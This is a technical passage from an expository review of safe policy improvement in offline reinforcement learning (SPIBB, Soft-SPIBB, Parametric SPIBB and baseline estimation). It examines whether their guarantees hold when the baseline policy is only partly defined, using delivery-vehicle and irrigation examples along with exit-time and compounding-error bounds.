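The squared change in an action's probability, divided by its baseline probability, is 0.02 for a rise from 0.50 to 0.60. For a rise from 0.01 to 0.11 it is 1, which is fifty times as large. Many algorithms treat these two changes alike because they limit only the total amount of probability that moves, and both changes move 0.10. Sarafian and colleagues show that such a limit leaves the shortfall unbounded. They instead cap the ratio of the new probability to the baseline probability, $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi_b(a \mid s)$, for example at 1.5.

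Their analysis concerns estimation errors, but a cap on the ratio also limits exits. In the delivery example, a cap of 1.5 allows the new policy to take the short route on 1.5% of trips, which raises exits from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 trips. The cap also reduces the possible gain to less than 0.01 per trip. Raising the share of short trips from 1% to 100% would take twelve rounds of improvement, each with a new log. The later logs would contain many more short trips and probably some blockages.

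The protection weakens when an exit takes several decisions, because the ratios along a trajectory multiply, as they do in importance sampling. If each ratio is capped at 1.5, an exit that requires ten amplified actions in a row can become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely.

### Slips and changed conditions

Slips add a new risk of exits if they were absent or rarer when the baseline was in control. For example, a worn steering system may turn the delivery vehicle onto the untried road even though its policy chose the long route, and a neural network trained to reproduce a policy may occasionally output a different action. The random moves on the grid of Laroche and colleagues do not add this risk. They belong to the environment, so they affect the logged trajectories in the same way, and the log contains evidence of them.

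Even an exact description of a closed policy does not protect against these errors. If each step has a 0.001 probability of a slip that leads out of the covered states, a run of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of leaving them.

Leaving the logged states does more harm if the agent can't return to them. Mao and colleagues point out that most algorithms that learn from a log never train the policy in states outside it, so the policy's behavior there is uncontrolled and may take the agent further away at each step. They compared the states in a log from a simulated running robot with those that several learned policies reached. Two standard algorithms that discourage unsupported actions still produced policies that entered unlogged states. In some of these states, even the best possible policy could achieve only a very low value.

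A change in the start state or environment can lead even the baseline into states it does not cover. If the vehicle moves to another depot, the baseline may not cover its first state. If roadworks begin on the long route, a policy that always takes that route may reach a position its designer never considered. Neither restricting the new policy to the baseline's actions nor returning the baseline unchanged prevents this.

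### How much depends on the missing actions

However an exit comes about, its effect on a policy's value depends on how early it happens and how much the outcomes can differ afterwards. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps before the exit, with $\tau = \infty$ if the agent never exits. Take a partly defined policy $\pi$ and two completions of it, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Their values differ by at most

$$\lvert \rho(\pi^{c_1},M)-\rho(\pi^{c_2},M)\rvert \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]\,(V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}})$$

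where $V_{\text{high}}$ and $V_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest values possible in the uncovered states.

If both completed policies are run with the same random numbers, they take the same actions, visit the same states and collect the same rewards until the exit. After that, their values may differ by up to $V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}}$, and a difference that begins $\tau$ steps into the run is multiplied by $\gamma^{\tau}$. A run without an exit contributes nothing. Averaging over runs gives the bound. It can't be improved in general, because the two sides are equal if one completion obtains the highest value after every exit and the other obtains the lowest.

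This bound is a deduction from the definitions and not a published result about completions, but it has a close published relative. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, present a method that learns a model of the environment from a log and marks the state-action pairs where the model may be inaccurate as unknown. They compare the real environment with a second one in which every unknown pair leads to a permanent state with the worst possible reward. Their proof also runs a policy in both environments together until they separate. With rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, the policy's value differs by at most

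$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$$

where $T$ is the time at which the policy first takes an unknown pair. The fraction is the range of possible values, so only the event that stops the clock is different.

If the chance of an exit is the same number $q$ in every step, the expected discount factor at the exit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}] = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

For rewards between −1 and 1, this gives the following bounds.

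| Discount factor | Exit chance per step | Expected discount factor at exit | Range of values | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 200 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 200 | 99 |

For values between −1 and 1, a tolerance $\zeta$ of 0.1 is 5% of the range. In the first row, the missing actions can change the value by at most 1.9% of the range, which is within this tolerance. In the second row, they can change it by 16%, so no guarantee with a 5% tolerance could hold for every completion of the new policy unless we know something else about the uncovered states.

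The low figure in the first row depends heavily on discounting. With an exit chance of 0.001 per step, 63% of runs exit within 1,000 steps, but at a discount factor of 0.95 a loss that far ahead has almost no weight. If an exit can wreck the machine, the user should also check the undiscounted probability.

Counting only the first arrival also matters. Kidambi and colleagues show that $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}]$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted share of time that the policy spends on unknown pairs. If we apply this cruder bound to uncovered states and the agent never returns after an exit, every later step counts as a new arrival, so the bound in the first row is about 15 instead of 0.75.

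The same theorem has two further terms, which bound how much a change of conditions can lower the return. They depend on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A distance of $D$ between the true and the estimated start distribution can lower the return by up to $2R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)$, and a distance of $\alpha$ between the true and the estimated transitions can lower it by up to $2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$. Kidambi and colleagues use these terms for errors in a learned model, but the argument applies equally to two real environments, the logged one and the one where the new policy runs. At a discount factor of 0.95 and with rewards between −1 and 1, a distance of 0.01 can lower the return by up to 0.4 if it is in the start distribution and up to 7.6 if it is in the transitions. The second figure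 is much larger because the transitions can be wrong at every step.

### Compounding errors

Research on imitation learning met the same problem earlier. There, a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, and the recordings show only the states that the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors in the copy can compound, so that the bound on the loss grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a policy over $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. If a copy $\hat\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^{*}$ with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states that the expert visits, then

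$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of opportunities for a first mistake. Until then, the copy is on the expert's path, where the error rate $\epsilon$ applies, so the probability of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most $T\epsilon$. The other factor comes from the steps after the mistake. The copy may then be in states that no demonstration contains, where its error rate could be anything, and each of the remaining steps, at most $T$, may add the maximum loss of 1. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, at most one run in ten contains a mistake, but each mistake may add a loss of up to 100, so the bound on the extra loss is 10. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound. The actual loss can't keep growing at this rate, because a run of $T$ steps has a total loss of at most $T$.

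Some problems do show quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. At an error rate of 0.001, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps, whereas multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives 0.1.

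The exit-time bound grows in the same way, with the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $T$. For a small exit chance $q$ and rewards between −1 and 1, it is roughly $2q/(1-\gamma)^2$. With the exit chance fixed at 0.001, increasing the horizon from 20 to 100 steps therefore raises the bound in the table from 0.75 to 18, a factor of 24.

The growth is only linear under two conditions. First, the error rate $\epsilon$ must hold in the states that the copy itself reaches, including those it reaches after mistakes. Second, a single wrong action must have a limited cost. Let $u$ now be a number, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues then prove

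$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^{*}) + uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can recover within a few steps from any mistake, $u$ doesn't grow with the length of the task. With $u=3$, the bound in the example above falls from 10 to 0.3. If some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, even a program that can question the expert during training does no better than one that copies the demonstrations, so the difficulty doesn't come from a poor choice of algorithm.

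In practice, how much the losses grow with the length of the task depends on why the copy is wrong. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments in which the learner could observe less of the situation than the expert. The losses of plain copying increased strongly with task length, whereas earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little increase when the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. The paper suggests that the growth comes mainly from the learner's inability to represent the expert's policy, rather than from a shortage of data. The steel plant's launching rule would be an example if an analyst estimated it from the ladles' positions but not the time since the last launch.

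Noise in the records can also make the loss depend on the length of the task. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a problem in which the expert always takes the same action but the records sometimes show another. A copy that actually takes the other action sometimes is hard to distinguish from the expert, and its small departures add up over the run.

When actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles, errors can grow even faster than quadratically. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that errors can grow exponentially when a copy is trained to keep its average distance from the expert's actions small. It also shows that growth is linear again if the system is stable (the effects of small disturbances die out) and the copy's behavior changes smoothly from one state to the next.

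These results apply to safe policy improvement when the analyst has to estimate the baseline from the log or stores it in a neural network. But a partly defined baseline may not meet the conditions for linear growth. Ross and colleagues satisfy the first condition with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the current copy, asks the expert for the right action in every state the copy reaches, and trains the next copy on all the answers so far. A doctor could supply these answers, but a written rule has none for an uncovered state. The second condition involves the number $u$, which depends on what the expert does after a wrong action. If that action leads to an uncovered state, the baseline defines no next action, so $u$ cannot be calculated. To show that the loss grows only linearly, one needs either a completion that reliably leads back to the covered states or a proof that no single mistake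 leads out of them.

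## Does the safety guarantee of baseline bootstrapping still hold?

For SPIBB, the answer depends mainly on whether the baseline is closed. If it is, and if the baseline produced the log, the published guarantee holds in full, even though the baseline has no rules for the uncovered states. Laroche and colleagues don't consider partly defined baselines, so one has to deduce this result and most of its limits from their definitions and proof.

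### The proof in outline

The estimated model is unreliable on bootstrapped pairs, yet the new policy still takes those actions whenever the baseline would. The proof gets around this by regrouping the steps of a trajectory. Laroche and colleagues replace each action $a$ by an option, which is a small program that runs for one or more steps before the agent decides again. The option for $a$ can start only in states where $a$ has reached the count threshold. It takes $a$ once. In each state that follows, it takes every bootstrapped action with the probability that the baseline gives to that action. With the remaining probability,

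$$\beta(s) = \sum_{a \notin B(s)} \pi_b(a \mid s),$$

it ends, and the agent chooses a new option.

In the irrigation example, "no water" is the only bootstrapped action in dry soil, and its baseline probability is 0.05. An option that arrives in dry soil therefore ends there with probability 0.95, and the controller then chooses between light and heavy watering. Otherwise, the option withholds water and continues to the next state.

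The result is a semi-Markov decision process, in which a single decision can take several time steps. The bootstrapped actions are now part of the environment's dynamics, and only the free choices remain. Every policy that copies the baseline on the bootstrapped pairs corresponds to a policy over these options, and vice versa.

The regrouping helps because each option begins with a pair that the log contains at least $N_{\wedge}$ times. After each of those occurrences, the baseline itself went on acting. The log therefore contains at least $N_{\wedge}$ samples of the whole option, including its bootstrapped steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in every option's estimated outcome is at most

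$$\xi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_{\wedge}}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}$$

From this, Laroche and colleagues show that the estimated performance of any policy that copies the baseline on the bootstrapped pairs is wrong by at most $2\xi V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing the new policy with the baseline involves two such estimates, so the errors can add up to $4\xi V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the first term of the formula for $\zeta$ given earlier. They suspect, but have not proved, that half of this term would be enough, which would cut the required threshold to a quarter.

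A footnote in the proof adds the condition that the baseline must have generated the trajectories. If another policy had continued after $a$, the log would contain samples of a different program.

### States in which nobody decides

No option can start in a state where every action is bootstrapped. Laroche and colleagues note this in their appendix and say it does no harm. In such a state $\beta(s) = 0$, so no option ends there, and they call these states unreachable.

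That word could mislead someone whose baseline has gaps. The agent has no decision to make in such a state, but it may well pass through one, and the baseline's probabilities then determine everything it does. The proof depends on the baseline more in these states than anywhere else.

The blocked position $u$ in the delivery example is such a state if the log contains no visit to it. The option "short" leads to $u$ with probability 0.01, and there it has to follow the baseline's choice between waiting and pushing. If the baseline has no rule for $u$, the option has no defined outcome on that branch and therefore no value. The state $v$ does not cause this problem, because it can be reached only by the untried road, and the log contains no trips on that road.

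### Why a closed baseline is enough

Suppose that the baseline generated the log and that the threshold $N_{\wedge}$ is at least 1. Then $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$ for every covered state $s$ and every action $a$ that the new policy may take there. If the pair is bootstrapped, the new policy copied its probability from the baseline, so the baseline may take $a$ too. Otherwise $a$ is the favored action $a^{*}$, and the log contains it in $s$ at least $N_{\wedge}$ times. The baseline must therefore have taken $a$ in $s$, which it could only do if it gave $a$ a positive probability.

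The new policy thus uses only actions in the baseline's support, so it can reach only states the baseline can reach. If the baseline is closed, the new policy never needs a missing probability.

This part of the result involves no confidence level or minimum log size. It holds even for the small thresholds people use in practice, and also for the looser variant of SPIBB, which never raises the probability of a bootstrapped action.

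The performance guarantee still holds, which we can prove by completing the baseline with arbitrary rules for the states where it is undefined. The completed baseline is an ordinary policy, so the theorem applies to it. Since the original baseline is closed, the choice of completion affects neither the log nor the baseline's performance. It doesn't affect SPIBB's calculations for the logged states either, because the estimated model's transitions lead only to states in the log. The new policy therefore meets the safety criterion with the same $\zeta$ and $\delta$ as if the designer had written a rule for every state.

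A closed baseline also allows a better bound. Before applying the theorem, one can delete from the model every state that the baseline can't reach. The remaining states are all covered, so the number of covered states can replace $|S|$ in the formulas. If a plant has 1,000 possible states and its designer wrote rules for 100 of them, then with the settings used earlier, the SPIBB formula requires about 100 million observations per pair instead of 900 million.

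In the delivery example, "untried" has a count of zero, so SPIBB copies the baseline's zero probability, whatever value the algorithm assigns to that road. If the designer had also written a rule for $u$, the baseline would be closed, and the new policy would need no further rules, no matter how often it took the short route.

The threshold has to be at least 1 because at zero no pair counts as bootstrapped and SPIBB becomes the plain optimizer, whose behavior depends on the value the software assigns to actions without data. Laroche and colleagues tried both the highest and the lowest possible starting values for their plain optimizer. It performed very poorly with the highest because it kept choosing actions that did not appear in the data, so they used the lowest in all their reported results.

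Whether a baseline is closed still has to be established from knowledge of the environment, and slips or changed conditions can still cause exits.

### If the baseline is open

With an open baseline, the new policy can still exit only at states where the baseline could exit, but nothing limits how often it exits. The proof now requires information about what happens after an exit.

Whatever the old system did after an exit acted as a completion $c$, so the log came from the completed baseline $\pi_b^{c}$. The theorem therefore applies to $\pi_b^{c}$ if the response to an exit depends only on the current state and stays the same under the new policy. In practice, this means keeping the old arrangements, such as the same operator on call or the same emergency stop.

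Now suppose that the new installation handles exits differently, by some completion $c'$. Combining the theorem with the exit-time bound from the previous section gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi'^{\,c'},M^{*}) \;\ge\; \rho(\pi_b^{c},M^{*}) \;-\; \zeta \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]\,(V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}})$$

where $\tau$ is the time of the new policy's first exit. For a delivery vehicle that always takes the short route, the last term is $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$, which is more than the whole value of the baseline.

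Keeping the old arrangements doesn't make a small threshold safe. If the vehicle pushes half the time in $u$, both before and after the change, the baseline is worth 7.969 and the policy that always takes the short route is worth 4.9. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB can easily choose the second policy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because returns in this example can be as low as −1000. With $V_{\max} = 1000$, four states (including the end of the trip), five actions and $\delta = 0.1$, the first term of $\zeta$ is at least

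$$4 \times 1000 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{10}\log 6400} \approx 5300$$

even without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which could only increase it. The difference between the best and the worst possible trip is 1,010, so the theorem rules out nothing here. Reducing the term to 1 would take a threshold of about 280 million. Since the baseline takes the short route once in a hundred trips, the vehicle would need 28 billion trips to reach it.

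### If the baseline didn't produce all the counts

If an analyst estimates the baseline from relative frequencies in the log, the estimate for a visited state gives positive probability only to actions that the true baseline took there, so the new policy stays within the true baseline's support. In an unvisited state, a uniform default over all actions may choose one that the true baseline never takes, and the agent can then reach states that the true baseline never reaches.

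The argument fails earlier when the log comes from several policies, because a high count no longer shows that the baseline takes the action. Suppose a log contains 1,000 ordinary trips and 20 on which a test driver took the untried road. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB no longer bootstraps "untried". If the test trips went well, SPIBB gives it a probability of at least 0.99, even though the baseline gave it zero.

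If the test driver took every action in $v$ at least ten times, SPIBB has enough data there and doesn't need the baseline. If the driver took one action 15 times and the other 5 times, SPIBB bootstraps the second action, which requires a baseline probability that doesn't exist.

SPIBB requires that the baseline collect the data. Laroche and colleagues call this requirement a limiting factor and tested what happens without it. On the 5-by-5 grid, they generated the logs with a policy that moves at random and kept the old baseline as the fallback. SPIBB still clearly outperformed its competitors, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or lower and the log had at most 20 trajectories. The plain optimizer became safe with 100 trajectories, because no action is rarely tried when moves are random. They conclude that in practice the requirement only ensures that the log contains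 the baseline's usual trajectories. That seems right for their baseline, which covers all 25 cells. When the baseline is only partly defined, the requirement also keeps the new policy inside the covered states, which this experiment could not test.

The same issue arises in large problems with continuous states, where exact counts are useless because no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues therefore use pseudo-counts in a simulated helicopter task. Each logged occurrence of an action adds one minus the distance between the state where it occurred and the current state, or nothing if that distance is more than 1. For example, ten occurrences at a distance of 0.5 count as five observations. An action can thus pass the threshold in a state where the baseline never takes it, because the baseline often takes it in nearby states. This could not happen in their test because the baseline gave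 every action a positive probability in every state. It could happen with a hand-written controller that brakes at one speed but never at a slightly lower one.

### Soft-SPIBB

Soft-SPIBB gives each state a budget for error-weighted changes to the baseline policy. Whether it keeps a closed policy closed depends on how the software treats actions that never occur in the log. If it gives these actions an infinite error bound, as the formula implies, an unseen action outside the baseline's support keeps zero probability, and the reachability argument works as it does for SPIBB.

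A programmer has a reason to avoid the infinity, because in ordinary computer arithmetic infinity times zero gives an error value instead of zero. Suppose the software counts an unseen pair as one observation. Nadjahi and colleagues ran their main comparison on random problems with 50 states and 4 actions and a budget of 2. With $\delta = 0.1$ and their error function for action values,

$$e_Q(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\log\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}},$$

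the error is 4.07 for one observation and 0.41 for a hundred. Moving a probability $m$ from the well-observed action to the unseen one costs $4.48m$, so the budget would allow $m = 0.45$. The new policy could take an action that nobody has ever tried almost half the time. Anyone who wants to use Soft-SPIBB with a partly defined baseline should check this detail in the code.

Soft-SPIBB has a further weakness that concerns every baseline, including fully defined ones. Nadjahi and colleagues proved two bounds. Their algorithms rely on the second, which requires that uncertainty not grow too quickly along a trajectory. For some constant $\kappa < 1/\gamma$, every state-action pair has to satisfy

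$$\sum_{s',a'} e_P(s',a')\,\pi_b(a' \mid s')\,T(s' \mid s,a) \;\le\; \kappa\, e_P(s,a)$$

where $e_P$ bounds the error of the estimated transition probabilities. The left side is the expected error at the next pair. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, prove that for every discount factor there is an environment that violates this condition, whatever the baseline and whatever the log, as long as the log contains every pair at least once.

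The counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. Each final state therefore gets on average $1/n$ as many visits as the start. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so the average error at the next state is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times the error at the start. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the condition requires this factor to be less than 1.053, but with two final states it is already at least 1.41. For example, a log with 100 starts and 50 visits to each of two final states violates the condition.

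Scholl and colleagues conclude that the Soft-SPIBB algorithms are not provably safe, contrary to the original paper's claim. In their counterexample, the agent has no choice of action, so no policy can do badly. The example shows that the proof doesn't cover ordinary random environments, but not that the algorithms produce bad policies. In experiments by Nadjahi and colleagues, Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs.

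The repair goes back to their first bound, which doesn't need the condition on uncertainty. It requires instead that the new policy be advantageous, meaning that in every state

$$\sum_{a} \pi'(a \mid s)\, Q^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s,a) \;\ge\; V^{\pi_b}_{\hat M}(s)$$

A policy is advantageous if an agent that chose one action by it and then went back to the baseline would do at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model. One round of improvement guarantees this, but several rounds may not, because later rounds use the values of the improved policy. In the irrigation example, the second round moved the probability of 0.95 to light watering after its value had risen to 3.4. Under the baseline's values, that choice gives $0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.15$, less than the baseline's 2.5, so the policy is not advantageous.

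Nadjahi and colleagues had already tested versions that stop after one round. These were no safer in practice, and as the logs grew they performed worse than the versions that keep iterating. Scholl and colleagues instead add the requirement to the algorithm and prove that the result, Adv-Soft-SPIBB, is safe. Their variant Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB has no such proof but performed best among the SPIBB algorithms in their tests.

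For a closed baseline, the corrected guarantee still holds at the start state if unseen actions have infinite error. The values of uncovered states don't affect the requirement. The new policy gives every unseen action the same probability as the baseline does, so the terms for those actions cancel. In the estimated model, all other actions lead to logged states, which a closed baseline covers.

The bound is $\zeta = \epsilon V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget. With a budget of 2, $V_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, it allows a loss of 40, although no value can exceed 1. A tolerance of 0.1 requires a budget of 0.005. For the problems with 50 states, the policy could then shift its whole probability from one action to another only if each action had about 2.7 million observations. This is a real improvement on the SPIBB formula, which requires about 55 million, but it is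 consistent with the finding of Scholl and colleagues that the bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data.

### Parametric SPIBB

Engelen and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed by using known structure. For instance, a robot on a slippery floor may slip with the same unknown probability $p$ wherever it stands. A parametric Markov decision process expresses this by labeling each transition with a formula in unknown parameters, so every move of the robot has the labels $p$ and $1-p$. Parametric SPIBB pools the data of all state-action pairs with the same set of labels to estimate their transition probabilities, and it bootstraps a pair only if the pooled count is below the threshold.

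In tests by Engelen and colleagues, pooling sometimes greatly reduced the amount of data needed. They used five simulated environments and repeated each experiment with 1,024 random seeds. They measured average performance over all seeds, the worst 10%, and the worst 1%. They set the threshold to 200 and also ran rock-paper-scissors with a threshold of 1,000.

| Environment | States | Actions | Parameters | Effect of pooling on the data needed |
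|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 25 | 4 | 1 | Reduced more than a hundredfold |
| Resource gathering | 376 | 4 | 1 | Reduced |
| Pac-Man | 498 | 5 | 0 | None, since it has no shared parameters |
| Taxi | 501 | 6 | 300 | Reduced |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1,321 | 3 | 9 | Reduced more than a hundredfold |

The rock-paper-scissors game shows where the savings come from. Over 20 rounds, the opponent's move probabilities depend only on the player's previous move, with a slight preference for the move that would have beaten it. Most of the roughly 4,000 state-action pairs therefore fall into three classes, and every round adds data to one of them. The largest saving came in the taxi environment, where the researchers combined pooling with a preliminary step that removes actions no optimal policy would take.

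When the baseline is only partly defined, pooling removes SPIBB's protection. The reachability argument relies on a high count to show that the baseline took the action, but a high pooled count shows only that the baseline took some action with the same labels. In the delivery example, "long" always ends the trip and "untried" always leads to $v$. Each has a single possible outcome, with the constant 1 as its only label, so the definition puts both in the same class. After 1,000 trips, "untried" has a pooled count of about 990, although the vehicle has never been on that road. Parametric SPIBB may then give "untried" all the probability that "long" had, and the vehicle arrives in $v$. This follows from the published update rule, but Engelen and colleagues don't discuss it.

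Pooling can also remove the need for a baseline in an uncovered state. In $u$, waiting and pushing each have one certain outcome as well, so both have high pooled counts even though $u$ was never visited. The algorithm can then determine that waiting is better, provided that the rewards are known, as Engelen and colleagues assume. A problem arises when pooling leads the agent into an uncovered state where at least one action has too little pooled data. For example, if one action in $v$ is to ford a river, and no logged action shares its unknown chance of success, SPIBB has to copy a baseline probability that doesn't exist.

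Even where pooling makes the baseline unnecessary, the program may still fail. The published SPIBB algorithm computes the free probability in a state by adding up the baseline's probabilities for the well-observed actions. For a complete baseline, this sum equals 1 minus the total probability of the bootstrapped actions. But if the software stores a row of zeros for an uncovered state $u$, the sum gives 0 and the subtraction gives 1. Only the subtraction produces a usable policy in $u$.

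The experiments could not have revealed any of these problems. According to the appendix, Engelen and colleagues built each baseline from an optimal policy by taking some probability from the best action and spreading it over all the others. The amount was one half in the gridworld, one fifth in resource gathering and one twentieth in the other three environments. Every action therefore has a positive probability in every state, so the baselines have no uncovered states and no unsupported actions. Laroche and colleagues also state that in all their experiments the baselines could take every action in every state.

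The reachability argument would hold again if the algorithm treated every state-action pair with a baseline probability of zero as bootstrapped, whatever its count. Supported actions would still benefit from the pooled data, and a closed baseline would again produce a closed policy.

That change would not resolve a second difficulty, which also affects fully defined baselines. Engelen and colleagues write that pooling leaves SPIBB's correctness proof unchanged because it only merges identical experiments. That is true of single transitions, but the proof outlined above needs samples of whole options, and two pairs with the same labels may lead to different states and so to different continuations.

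Suppose the baseline does have a rule for $v$, which is to ford the river, and the untried road gives a reward of 9 on the way. The pooled data show that the road leads to $v$, but the log contains nothing about the ford. The software has to assign $v$ a value. If that value is zero, the road looks better than the long route, and parametric SPIBB takes it even if the ford usually wrecks the vehicle. Raising the threshold doesn't help for long, since every trip on the long route adds to the pooled count. If the software assigns $v$ the lowest possible value, the algorithm avoids the road. So the guarantee seems to depend on an implementation detail that doesn't appear in the theorem. This objection comes from comparing the two papers and is not a published finding.

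### How much loss the guarantee allows

In the taxi, resource gathering and rock-paper-scissors environments, some seeds produced policies worse than the baseline. The losses were larger with pooling, because one unlucky estimate then affects many pairs. Engelen and colleagues point out that a higher threshold suppresses this effect, as the additional run with 1,000 observations showed, and that every loss stayed within the allowed $\zeta$.

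That second point is weak support because the allowed losses are so large. At a threshold of 200 and $\delta = 0.05$, the allowed loss is about 2,895 in the taxi environment and about 41 in rock-paper-scissors. A rock-paper-scissors player gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 for a defeat, so total scores over 20 rounds can differ by at most 40, and no policy could have violated the bound. At a threshold of 1,000, the allowed loss is still 19, nearly half of that range.

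These two figures roughly follow the square-root rule, under which five times as many observations should divide the allowed loss by about 2.2. By the same rule, reducing the taxi environment's allowed loss from 2,895 to 10 would take a threshold of about 17 million observations.

The same arithmetic limits the benefit of completing a baseline to satisfy the theorem. If the baseline is closed, every completion gives the same guarantee. If it is open, the guarantee is relative to the completion used when the log was recorded, so a bad completion lowers the standard, and at practical thresholds the allowed loss may exceed any damage the missing rules could cause.

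## What happens if the missing actions are filled in by a default rule?

A default rule supplies actions in every uncovered state, so the baseline becomes a fully defined policy and every algorithm that needs its probabilities can run. The default could be a uniformly random action, a fixed action such as stopping or waiting, the action of the most similar covered state, or the output of a neural network trained to imitate the log. The same new policy can count as an improvement over the baseline under one of these rules and as worse than the baseline under another.

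Suppose a default rule controls the delivery vehicle in the blocked position $u$, whichever policy chooses the route. A uniformly random default pushes half the time, so the value $w$ at $u$ is −500. A default that copies the action from the most similar covered state might push too, because that state might be an ordinary position on the open road, where the vehicle drives on, and driving on at a blockage means pushing. A network trained on trips along open roads might also favor driving on and push with a probability of, say, 0.99.

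| Default in $u$ | $w$ | Baseline | Always "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | −500 | 7.969 | 4.9 |
| Wait | 0 | 8.019 | 9.9 |
| Most similar state (drive on) | −1000 | 7.919 | −0.1 |
| Imitation network | −990 | 7.920 | 0.0 |

The new policy is an improvement only with the waiting rule. The rows differ only in the rule used to fill in the missing actions, so the result depends on that choice. The results would be the same if the old system had handled blockages differently, because the baseline exits too rarely for its value to change much.

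### Uniformly random actions

The uniform rule comes from the method by which Simão and colleagues estimate an unknown baseline from its log:

$$\hat\pi_b(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} N(s,a)/N(s) & \text{if } N(s) > 0\\ 1/|A| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They assume that the true baseline has action probabilities in unvisited states too, and the second line merely stands in for them.

Their theorem compares the new policy with the true baseline, even though the algorithm never sees it. Suppose an algorithm that knows the baseline meets the safety criterion with tolerance $\zeta$ and failure probability $\delta$. With the estimate, it meets the criterion with

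$$\hat\zeta = \zeta + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}}, \qquad \hat\delta = \delta + 2\delta'$$

where $N$ is the number of trajectories, $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, and the user chooses $\delta'$.

The proof first uses the algorithm's existing guarantee to limit how far the new policy's performance can fall below the estimated baseline's. It then limits the gap in performance between the estimated and true baselines, which is at most $R_{\max}$ times the total difference in how often the two policies visit each state-action pair. Simão and colleagues bound this difference in visit frequencies by comparing both policies with the log. The log's frequencies are probably close to the true baseline's, because the true baseline generated the trajectories. They should be at least as close to the estimated baseline's, because the estimate was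 fitted to the same log.

Applying SPIBB's theorem to an estimated baseline seems to need more argument than the paper gives. The theorem assumes the log was sampled from a policy fixed in advance, whereas the estimated baseline depends on the log. Simão and colleagues justify the step by noting that the estimate was more likely than the true baseline to generate the log. This makes the estimate a plausible source of the data, but the log is still not a fresh sample from it.

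No setting of the algorithm can reduce the extra error term. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy, which is absurd. The term depends on the number of trajectories rather than the number of steps, because later states in a trajectory depend on earlier ones. For 50 states, 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta' = 0.05$, the term is about 22 with 1,000 trajectories, which is more than half the range of possible values. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories.

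The proof does not depend on the default being uniform. Simão and colleagues expect other estimates to work too, as long as the estimated policy could have generated the log. Any default meets this condition, because the log contains no decisions in unvisited states. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer random actions to waiting. In the delivery example, its bound allows for either default, since the extra term is about 380 after 1,000 trips, even without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

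If the baseline is closed, the comparison in the theorem makes sense under any default rule, but random actions in an unvisited state can still lead the agent out of the covered states.

### How the uniform rule performed in experiments

Simão and colleagues tested the estimate on randomly generated environments with 50 states and 4 actions. Each action could lead to at most 4 states, and the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. In the harder setting, the baseline's performance was nine tenths of the way from that of a uniformly random policy to that of the optimal one. The logs contained 10 to 2,000 trajectories, and the count threshold was 7. They repeated each setting 250,000 times and scaled the results so that the true baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1.

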